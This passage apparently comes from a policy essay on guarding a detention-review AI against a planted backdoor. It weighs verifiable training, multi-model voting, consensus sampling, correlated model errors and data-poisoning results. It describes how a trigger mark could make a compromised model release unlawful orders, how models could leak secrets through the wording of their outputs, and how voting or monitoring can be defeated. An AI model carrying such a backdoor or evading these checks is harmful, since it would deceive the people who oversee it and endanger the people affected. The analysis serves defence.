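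Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and occasionally rerun an update. On a model of 2 billion weights, this added at most 19 per cent to training time. The auditor must already have the starting weights, so the method cannot show that they were random, though the parties can ensure this by drawing them jointly. The fast version also depends on a small program that runs on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot alter or imitate it.

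### Chips that vouch for the work

Secure hardware can spare the auditor from rerunning anything. The processor encrypts its memory and signs a statement identifying the software it loaded, and outsiders check the signature against the manufacturer's records. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes an early demonstration that used a security chip to tie a model's weights to particular code and data. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning and did not address poisoned data.

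Secure mode now slows training modestly on a single machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent on a computer with eight Nvidia chips, using the number format they recommend. They work for the company Confidential.ai. They did not measure training across several machines, which a run on thousands of chips requires, and secure mode blocks the usual fast route for data between machines.

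The larger weakness is physical access. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with access to the machine can defeat the signed statements, and that Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope for their products. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic. The parties would have to guard the machine room together, and each would have to trust the chip manufacturers.

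### Proofs instead of reruns

A trainer can also prove mathematically that it followed the agreed rules, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the machine or its owner. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the data or the weights. The main obstacle is still the amount of computation such proofs require.

The system in *zkDL* (2023) could prove a training update for a network of 10 million weights in less than a second. Another system, Kaizen, proves each training step and then combines the results into one short proof (*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, 2025). *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 1.1 million training steps of the larger Apertus model one after another would take 31 years, even if each step were as small as one of VGG-11's.

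Fine-tuning is easier to prove if it trains only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving each step of such training takes 17 to 31 seconds. A final stage of 1,000 steps would then take five to nine hours to prove, so the parties could perhaps prove the stage in which the guardian learns detention law and check only a sample of the rest.

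Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by proving only how the finished model scores on test texts, not how it was trained. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the texts, and the trainer proves the model's scores on them. For a model of 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Because the trainer commits before the texts are chosen, it can't tailor the model to them, but the proof covers only those texts. The auditor of a detention guardian would still have to guess the minister's mark to test for it.

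### A flaw that everyone approved

Like the spot checks on Apertus, these methods compare training with an agreed record, so they miss poison in data that the parties approved. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the parties accepted in advance. Donaghy and colleagues say that an audit does not remove a model's biases but shows the auditor which data could have caused them.

More approvers do not necessarily make poisoned data easier to find. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. If 250 surviving documents are enough for a backdoor, the attacker has to plant about 287 million tokens, which is less than 0.0003 per cent of the data. They also describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly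 how the attack worked. The court, the opposition and the university could each inspect the same examples and approve them in good faith. If all three rely on one contractor's advice about what to look for, the second and third approvals add very little protection.

Zcash had a flaw of this kind. In March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the currency, found a mistake in the published method that the 2016 ceremony had followed. The method produced some numbers that it should have left out, and anyone who understood their significance could have used them to counterfeit coins. The six participants' honesty made no difference, because they had all correctly followed a faulty procedure. The company removed the flaw that October and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. The mistake was accidental and appeared in a paper that specialists had been able to read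 for years. A poisoned example in a guardian's training data would probably be harder to notice, because its author would have tried to make it look ordinary.

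## Can several guardians outvote one that has a planted exception?

Shared control still produces a single guardian, so a flaw that every party approves can affect all its decisions. A certifying body could instead commission guardians from several developers, each with its own data, code and staff, and have them vote on every detention order. An exception in one guardian would then affect the outcome only if enough of the others voted the same way.

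deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose this arrangement for AI systems in general. Several models, ideally from different vendors, would answer the same question in parallel, and a majority could override a faulty or malicious one. Their precedent is the Space Shuttle, whose four main computers ran in step and voted out any that disagreed. They report no experiments, and the case for voting is mostly arithmetic. It assumes that corrupting one guardian makes it no easier to corrupt the next, which may be false if the developers share data or methods.

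### How many votes should a release need?

Suppose that n guardians read each order, that f of them are compromised, and that the prison may admit someone only if at least t guardians vote to release the order. If the order is unlawful, the honest guardians vote to block it and the compromised ones can supply only f votes for release. The order fails as long as t is greater than f. If the order is lawful, the compromised guardians may withhold their votes, which leaves n − f honest ones. The order goes through as long as t is no greater than n − f. The threshold therefore has to satisfy

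f + 1 ≤ t ≤ n − f,

which is possible only if n is at least 2f + 1. In other words, honest guardians must outnumber compromised ones.

If two of five guardians are compromised, t, the number of votes needed to release an order, has to be 3. When the order against the journalist arrives with the minister's mark, the two compromised guardians vote to release it and the three honest ones vote to block it, so the order falls one vote short. If the compromised guardians try to protect a gang leader from a lawful arrest, the three honest ones can release the order without them.

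The table shows what happens at other thresholds, assuming that each of the five guardians has a 20 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others.

| Votes needed for release | Compromised guardians needed to release an unlawful order | Chance of that many | Compromised guardians needed to block a lawful order | Chance of that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 5 | 0.03% |
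| 2 | 2 | 26% | 4 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 5.8% | 3 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.7% | 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.03% | 1 | 67% |

At a threshold of three, voting cuts the risk from 20 per cent for a single guardian to about 6 per cent. Voting works much better when each developer is fairly secure. If each guardian had a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the risk would fall to about 0.1 per cent, but at 50 per cent voting would not reduce it.

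The derivation also assumes that honest guardians judge correctly. Suppose each wrongly releases 10 per cent of doubtful orders, and their mistakes are independent. Five honest guardians voting by majority would wrongly release fewer than 1 per cent. But if two of the five are compromised and always vote for release, a mistake by any one of the other three is enough, and the panel wrongly releases 27 per cent. A single honest guardian would do better, at 10 per cent, but the certifying body would need to know which one was honest.

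*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) observes that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal voters are almost evenly divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad. That may be true of generals deciding whether to attack a city. It doesn't protect a journalist whose arrest depends on whether "threat to public order" states an offence, because the minister's office would choose exactly the orders that divide the loyal guardians almost evenly.

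### Who counts the votes?

So far, everyone has been able to rely on the same vote count. Lamport's lecture slides give an example from aircraft, where three computers each decide whether to climb or dive. Three motors move the control surface, and any two can overpower the third. The motors' combined force decides the vote, so a faulty computer cannot misreport the result.

Without a trusted count, a compromised guardian can tell different people different things, such as "release" to the prison and "block" to the court's registry. Lamport and colleagues studied this problem through a story about Byzantine generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, even though some of the generals are traitors.

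If one of three generals is a traitor, the loyal ones cannot guarantee that they will both agree with each other and obey a loyal commander. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. The first lieutenant receives "attack", but the second says he was told to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He must obey the commander if the commander is loyal, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

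A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants now has three reports of the order, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the other two still have two true reports each. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If fewer could do it, three generals could each play the parts of up to f of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

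deVadoss and Artzt adopt this rule for AI models and require 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 to agree. With four guardians, one of them compromised, a decision needs three votes. Two contradictory decisions would need six votes from four guardians, so at least two guardians would have to vote both ways, and only one is dishonest.

Digital signatures make the extra guardians unnecessary. Lamport and colleagues showed that if nobody can forge or alter a message, loyal generals can agree on the commander's order no matter how many traitors there are. A guardian that signed "release" for the prison and "block" for the registry would leave proof that it had voted both ways. The prison could therefore require valid signatures from three of the five guardians, or one threshold signature that takes three shares of the key to produce. This brings the requirement back to 2f + 1, but most guardians must still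 be honest, because signatures prove only how each one voted.

### When refusing is the wrong answer

Lamport et al.'s "The Byzantine Generals Problem" has the lieutenants retreat if the commander sends no order. This ensures that the loyal lieutenants all act the same way, but retreating may still be the wrong decision. The detention law refuses admission when the guardians don't agree. This protects the journalist, but it also lets anyone who can prevent agreement block any admission.

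If all five guardians had to agree, a gang leader could block every arrest of a gang member by compromising just one guardian. If the police then obtained an override that the minister controlled, it would be more useful to the office than a planted exception, because it would work on any order and need no secret mark.

Refusal is even more dangerous when the guardian has to act to protect someone. Suppose the law also requires the guardians to order a prisoner's release once the time limit expires. Without that order, the journalist stays in the cell. Under a unanimity rule, the office needs only one guardian that fails to vote to block the release, and a missing vote could pass for a technical fault.

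deVadoss and Artzt suggest unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones. Locking someone up and letting someone go are both sensitive, however, so a certifying body also has to decide which mistake is worse. It could require four votes out of five to admit a prisoner but only two to free one whose time limit has expired. Two compromised guardians could then block lawful arrests or free prisoners too early, but they could not imprison the journalist or keep the journalist in prison by themselves.

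A disagreement could also go to a person, as deVadoss and Artzt recommend when models cannot reach consensus. If a duty judge had to decide split votes within six hours, a saboteur could delay an arrest but not veto it. The judge would have to be independent of the minister. Otherwise, a compromised guardian could send an order to a judge friendly to the minister by disagreeing with the other guardians.

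A lone dissenter may also be right. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth identifies it as a person. The car drives on, which is right only because the object really is a bag. Similarly, just one guardian might notice that a judge's approval was forged. The certifying body could let a single objection trigger a review without blocking the order.

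Dissenting votes can also be evidence of a planted exception. Each time the office used its mark, the log would show one or two guardians voting to release an order that the others had found unlawful. deVadoss and Artzt would have a supervisor restart or replace a module that the others outvote too often. That rule would miss an exception used twice a year, so the certifying body should look at which orders a guardian was outvoted on. Automatic replacement is also risky, because if compromised guardians became the majority, the supervisor would start removing the honest ones.

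### Choosing an answer that several models would give

Votes are easy to count when the only answers are "release" and "block". If the guardians also write reasoned rulings, two honest ones will almost never produce the same text. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability that the model would write that text. If several models would have written a ruling with similar probability, it probably doesn't come from an exception in one of them.

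Zamir was also one of the authors, with Goldwasser, of the 2022 proof that some backdoors are undetectable. Consensus sampling avoids that limit because it searches neither the weights nor the answer for signs of tampering. It starts with k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an answer, y.
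2. Compute the probability that each of the k models would have given y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

A model's risk is the probability that it gives a bad answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of the whole procedure is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The bound holds for any definition of a bad answer, so nobody has to write one down. It holds because the chance of producing an answer y in any one round is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to y. That average is at most the average over the s safest models, and running R rounds multiplies the chance by at most R.

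Suppose there are three guardians, two of them honest (k = 3, s = 2), and at most ten rounds (R = 10). When asked about the order against the journalist, each honest guardian gives the bad ruling with probability 0.000001, the correct ruling with probability 0.9, and a third, harmless ruling otherwise. The compromised guardian always gives the bad ruling.

| Ruling | Probability under the three guardians | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
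|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad** | 0.000001, 0.000001, 1 | 0.000001 | 0.333 | 0.000003 |
| **Correct** | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| **Harmless** | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.75 |

The averages of the two smallest probabilities add up to about 0.5, which is the chance that each round produces an answer. The chance that all ten rounds fail is 0.5 to the power 10, so the panel abstains about 0.1 per cent of the time. The bad ruling accounts for 0.000001 of that 0.5, so the overall risk is about 0.000002, well under the guaranteed limit of 0.00001. Picking a guardian at random and trusting its answer would give the bad ruling one time in three.

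The choice of s matters as much as the threshold does in a vote. With s = 1, the compromised guardian could make the panel always abstain by assigning zero probability to every answer the honest ones might give. With s = 3, the acceptance probability is always 1, so the procedure picks a guardian at random. Kalai and colleagues can limit abstention only when most of the models are safe.

The certifying body also has to compute the probabilities itself by running each guardian's weights. If it relied on the developers to report the probabilities, the dishonest developer could report 0.000001 for the bad ruling that its guardian always gives. That figure would match the other two guardians' probabilities, and the procedure would accept the ruling every time it came up.

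Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three image sources, one of which hid a made-up 20-digit card number in every picture. The method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts when allowed one round and on none when allowed four. The researchers call the test a sanity check, since the source that hid the numbers assigned its own pictures a probability of one, which made them easy to reject. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12 per cent.

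### Long rulings and repeated questions

The honest guardians in the worked example have identical probabilities, but real ones would differ in style, and small differences accumulate over a long ruling. Suppose two honest guardians choose between two equally good phrasings, and one picks the first phrasing 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. Their distributions overlap by 80 per cent for a single choice, but by only about 0.4 per cent for a ruling with 200 such independent choices. With a third, compromised guardian that never supports an honest answer, ten rounds would then end in abstention about 98 per cent of the time.

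Models may overlap somewhat more on real texts, because a model that adopts a convention early tends to keep to it. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments that found little overlap on long answers, even between models trained by the same method. One of their suggestions is to have a small model, too limited to hide anything sophisticated, write the answer using short hints from the larger ones.

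The guarantee also covers only one question at a time. A compromised guardian could hide information, such as a protected witness's address, in the wording of its rulings. Kalai and colleagues prove that each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits this way, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10. The card number in their experiment took 67 bits, so at that rate 20 rulings could be enough to leak it. Repetition also raises the risk of a bad ruling. If the police could submit the journalist's order 1,000 times, a risk of 0.000002 per attempt would grow to 0.2 per cent, so the law would have to limit resubmissions.

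Short verdicts largely avoid the overlap problem. If one honest guardian would release an order with a probability of 2 per cent and another with a probability of 5 per cent, their verdicts overlap by 97 per cent. But with only two possible answers, an ordinary vote works about as well as consensus sampling. In the worked example, a majority of three would give the bad ruling only if at least one honest guardian made a mistake, and the chance of that is also about 0.000002. The vote would never abstain or require the guardians' probabilities. A certifying body could settle the verdict by vote and use consensus sampling only for the written reasons, where abstaining would leave the verdict unexplained but not change it.

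Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. To defeat it with a backdoor, an attacker has to plant the same one in more than k − s models, whereas a single jailbreak often works on many models even if nobody has tampered with them.

### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. It records rejected candidates and, if all R rounds fail, shortlists up to s of those that came closest to acceptance. For each shortlisted candidate, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities assigned by the models, then returns the candidate with the largest total.

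The price is an additional term in the bound, which becomes

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (chance that all R rounds fail) × (chance that the final choice is bad).

In the example with three guardians, all ten rounds fail about 0.1 per cent of the time. If the bad ruling then gets onto the two-place shortlist, it wins, because the compromised guardian's certainty exceeds the honest guardians' 0.9. It gets onto the shortlist if it makes up at least nine of the ten rejected candidates, which has a probability of about 10 per cent. The total risk is therefore about 0.01 per cent, roughly 50 times that of the version that can abstain.

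The paper's simulations look much more favourable. On average, Reliable Consensus Sampling returned an answer from a safe model in 77 per cent of runs, compared with 13 per cent for the original. But the original abstained in 76 per cent of runs, which the paper's measure does not count as successes. It returned an answer from an unsafe model in only about 12 per cent of runs, compared with 23 per cent for the new version. When the two versions did answer, the new version's answers came from safe models more often, particularly when the unsafe models colluded.

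Abstaining is the better choice for detention orders if a judge is available to take the cases the guardians can't settle. The version that always answers makes more sense where delay would itself cause harm, such as when a guardian has only seconds to stop an unlawful use of force.

### Guardians that watch one another

The proposal closest to a panel of guardians is informal and openly speculative. Separate organisations would develop several extremely capable AI guardians, train them entirely apart, and have them monitor one another. No guardian could take a significant action alone, and if one behaved suspiciously, the others would investigate. The arrangement is modelled on the separation of powers, which limits what officials can do without assuming that they are virtuous. The proposal mainly addresses AI systems that develop bad goals by accident, but the same arrangement would make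 a planted exception less useful.

The proposal would let guardians shut one another down as well as vote. According to the proposal, a guardian might disable an honest one by mistake, or strike first because it expected an attack. People would have to settle disputes between systems that might be better than they are at presenting evidence. Separately trained guardians might also learn to coordinate without exchanging messages, by reacting to the same events. A detention panel can avoid some of these dangers by allowing its guardians only to vote and letting the certifying body decide whether to suspend one.

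Forethought says military AI should come from several independent projects, so that a secret loyalty in one provider's system does less damage. Projects with similar capabilities could also monitor one another's systems in high-stakes settings. This monitoring stops working if one project gets far ahead, because its rivals may no longer be able to recognise what its systems are doing. A panel of one commercial guardian and four much weaker public ones would have the same problem, because a well-disguised unlawful order might fool all four public guardians.

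Buying from several providers is not enough if people rely on only one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army has AI advisers from several companies, but most of its personnel use the most capable one. A group of officers hacks that system and has it tell everyone at once that the army supports their coup. A detention law could prevent similar reliance on a single guardian by making a detention order invalid unless the prison holds the required number of signed votes.

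In a later post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Forethought suggests logging all government use of AI and having other AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour. It notes that various South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, and worries that AI systems might remove this kind of check. It also concedes that some of its rules could slow AI adoption, and takes this seriously because a democracy has to survive foreign competition.

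Redundancy is expensive and slow. deVadoss and Artzt point out that tolerating one fault under the 3f + 1 rule takes four times the computation, and that the voting software can have its own bugs. At the prices assumed earlier for Apertus, the main training runs for five guardians of that size would cost $60 million to $90 million, not counting the cost of five separate teams. The delay matters less for a detention order than for a self-driving car, since a few extra minutes are unlikely to affect anyone's rights.

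Privacy is harder to protect. deVadoss and Artzt warn that sending the same personal data to every model conflicts with the European principle of using no more data than necessary. They recommend anonymising it first, but a guardian may need the journalist's identity to check that the judge approved the arrest of the right person. The certifying body could run all five guardians on its own servers so that the developers never see the files, but a single dishonest administrator might then be able to access every guardian.

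## How independent are models from different developers?

The case for a panel of guardians depends on the assumption that if one is compromised, the others are no more likely to be. Software engineers relied on a similar assumption when they proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. In this method, separate teams write the same program, and a majority vote settles any disagreement between the versions. It works well only if the versions seldom fail on the same input.

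### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

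Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million cases. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared failures occurred because programmers misunderstood the same mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer's check for whether three points lay on a straight line missed one of the two arrangements that count. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so distance and different teachers had not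 prevented them.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programs were too small and that the students who wrote them had worked without proper development standards or enough testing. They added that UCLA's own experiment had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that UCLA had counted identical faults in the code but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. They also cited a NASA experiment that used 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and again found that failures were not independent.

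They concluded only that independence did not hold for this one problem, a narrower claim than their critics suggested, and they never said that voting was useless. On average, a single version failed on about 700 cases in a million and a panel of three failed on about 40, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the panel would have failed on about one case in a million.

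Interest in the method has revived because language models can write extra versions cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. The early results look similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131, and another in which combining models brought less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent.

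### Language models choose the same wrong answers

The guardians would be language models, and several studies have measured how often such models err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

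In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared each of 130 models only with models of similar ability from other developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A certifying body that picks the five most capable guardians on the market may therefore get five that make unusually similar mistakes.

More recent models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, though with so few such problems the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Chen also measured how strongly errors were correlated between each pair of models, and the rate expected from those correlations was only 2.3 per cent.

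Pairwise comparisons can miss this because they don't determine how the whole group behaves. Suppose each of three guardians is wrong on 10 per cent of orders, and any two are wrong together on 4 per cent. All three could then be wrong together on 4 per cent of orders, or on none.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on a task closer to a guardian's work. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, much as a guardian must judge whether a police report supports the stated offence. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

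Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a standard formula,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide). With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five guardians with the same correlation would be worth about two.

### A shared mistake is not a shared exception

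All these studies measure unintended errors, and the correlation between those errors doesn't show whether several guardians share a planted exception. Five guardians could all misread the same vague wording even though only one of them has a backdoor. Five others could all release any order that carries the minister's mark and still rarely err together in the tests, because no test order carried the mark.

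More testing would not settle whether the models are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. An exception that the office uses twice a year is just as rare, and the office chooses when to use it.

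Shared mistakes still matter, because they let the ministry win a vote without corrupting anyone. A wording that gets an unlawful order past one guardian has a good chance of getting it past the others. If five honest guardians each wrongly release 10 per cent of doubtful orders and their mistakes always coincide, a majority vote also wrongly releases 10 per cent, compared with fewer than 1 per cent if their mistakes were independent.

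Once two of the five guardians are compromised, the effect reverses, because a mistake by any one honest guardian is then enough to cause a wrongful release. If the three honest guardians always err on the same orders, the panel's rate of wrongful releases falls from 27 per cent to 10 per cent.

### What several developers might share

A planted exception reaches several guardians at once only if a single source, called a common cause, compromises them all. The right-hand column of this table extends ordinary security practice to guardians.

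| Common cause | How it could reach several guardians | What a certifying body could require |
|---|---|---|
| **Public training data** | The same poisoned web pages enter several datasets | Records of every source, compared across developers |
| **Purchased datasets** | One supplier sells the same doctored files to everyone | A different supplier for each guardian |
| **Another company's model outputs** | One corrupted model writes or grades training answers for several guardians | Disclosure of every such model, and none used by two developers |
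| **Shared chips and software** | A flaw in a widely used training library affects every run | Different libraries and, where possible, different chips |
| **Staff who move between firms** | One recruited engineer works on two guardians in turn | A ban on working on more than one guardian |
| **Common owners or investors** | One shareholder puts pressure on several companies | Disclosure of large shareholdings, with a limit on holding stakes in two developers |

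Coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that developers train on overlapping public text, build on the same base models and use the same tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests that overlapping web text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures might explain this. Even Apertus, a publicly built model, relied on companies for chips, web text and sample answers.

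Some links between developers' models may not be public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer both got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. They knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A certifying body that saw such a match between two guardians should ask both developers to explain it, though the match would not prove that one model derives from the other.

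There seems to be no research on how often staff who move between developers, or investors the developers share, compromise several AI models at once. For a detention guardian, the interior ministry is a more obvious common cause, because it may be the only source of past detention orders. If the ministry doctored a few hundred of them, all five developers could train the same exception into their guardians without knowing it.

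### Two hundred and fifty documents

A poisoned common source might not need to be large. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. No attack succeeded with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

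The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the stage in which a guardian would learn detention law. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. So developers who share a poisoned source can't count on other data to dilute it, and a large developer may be no safer than a small one.

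The experiments have important limits. Producing gibberish, or switching from English to German in a second set of tests, is much simpler than releasing one kind of unlawful order while judging all others correctly. The experiments leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. A model of 13 billion weights is also modest in size. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining, the long first stage on general text, would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor somewhat.

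Later work suggests that the effects of poisoning may not survive further training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used poisoned public discussions to make models favour one named option over another. After training to follow instructions, a model of 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 per cent. The effect was a general preference that needed no trigger, so a backdoor might behave differently. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed, so a single constant number seems too simple.

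Other findings favour the attacker. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites follow-up studies in which poisoned content got into realistic collections of web text, and in which the trigger did not have to appear explicitly in the training data. Developers who searched poisoned data for the minister's mark might therefore find nothing.

### How a small common cause changes the vote

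Suppose three developers each build a guardian, two votes out of three decide, and each developer has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With p = 0.05, the chance that at least two are compromised is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.0071 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.7 per cent.

Now add a 2 per cent chance, q, that one common cause compromises all three, such as a poisoned dataset they all bought. The risk becomes

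q + (1 − q) × 0.7 per cent = 2 + 0.7 ≈ 2.7 per cent.

A source of trouble that is less likely than any single developer's failure has almost quadrupled the panel's risk and now accounts for about three quarters of it. The panel is still safer than a single guardian, which would have a risk of 6.9 per cent from the two sources together, but the usual ways of strengthening a panel no longer help much.

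| Arrangement | Chance that a majority is compromised |
|---|---|
| Three developers, no common cause | 0.7% |
| Three developers, 2% common cause | 2.7% |
| The same, with each developer's own risk halved to 2.5% | 2.2% |
| The same, with five developers instead of three | 2.1% |
| The same, with the common cause halved to 1% | 1.7% |

Hiring two more developers costs far more than buying a second dataset and does less good. Even with perfect security at every company, the risk would never fall below the 2 per cent from the common cause. That figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how likely such a cause is. It also leaves out causes that affect several developers without compromising all of them, and the chance that a government might put pressure on all the developers under its authority.

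### Checking for separation

A certifying body would need to know what went into each guardian. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) similarly recommends that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of all their training data, and predicts that auditing finished models without such records will eventually prove insufficient. Both proposals aim to protect a single developer's models. For a panel of guardians, the certifying body could also compare the developers' records and look for shared documents or suppliers.

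Completely separate training data is unrealistic, because every guardian needs a very large amount of text to learn to read, and most of it comes from the same public web. The certifying body could let developers share web text archived before anyone proposed the guardian, when nobody had a reason to plant an exception for it. It could require separate sources for everything newer, especially the detention orders.

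It could also test whether the guardians behave as if they were separate. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compare two models by compressing their answers to the same open-ended prompts. If the answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the models probably produce text in similar ways. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs that differed more on this measure chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often. When panels of five models answered by majority vote, those selected for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. The test needs only the models' outputs, so a certifying body could easily repeat it whenever a developer updates a guardian.

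Another test finds shared errors even if nobody knows the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) puts a claim and its opposite to each model separately. A guardian that accepts both "this order states an offence" and "this order does not state an offence" must be wrong about one of them, and if two guardians accept both claims about the same order, they share a mistake. With the models' written answers, this test found between 30 and 78 per cent of the errors that pairs of models shared. It misses cases in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

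Neither test would reveal a shared backdoor, but either could show that two supposedly separate guardians are closer relatives than their developers admitted.

### What diversity costs

Choosing guardians because they differ can mean choosing worse ones. Gorbett and colleagues write the chance that two models both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

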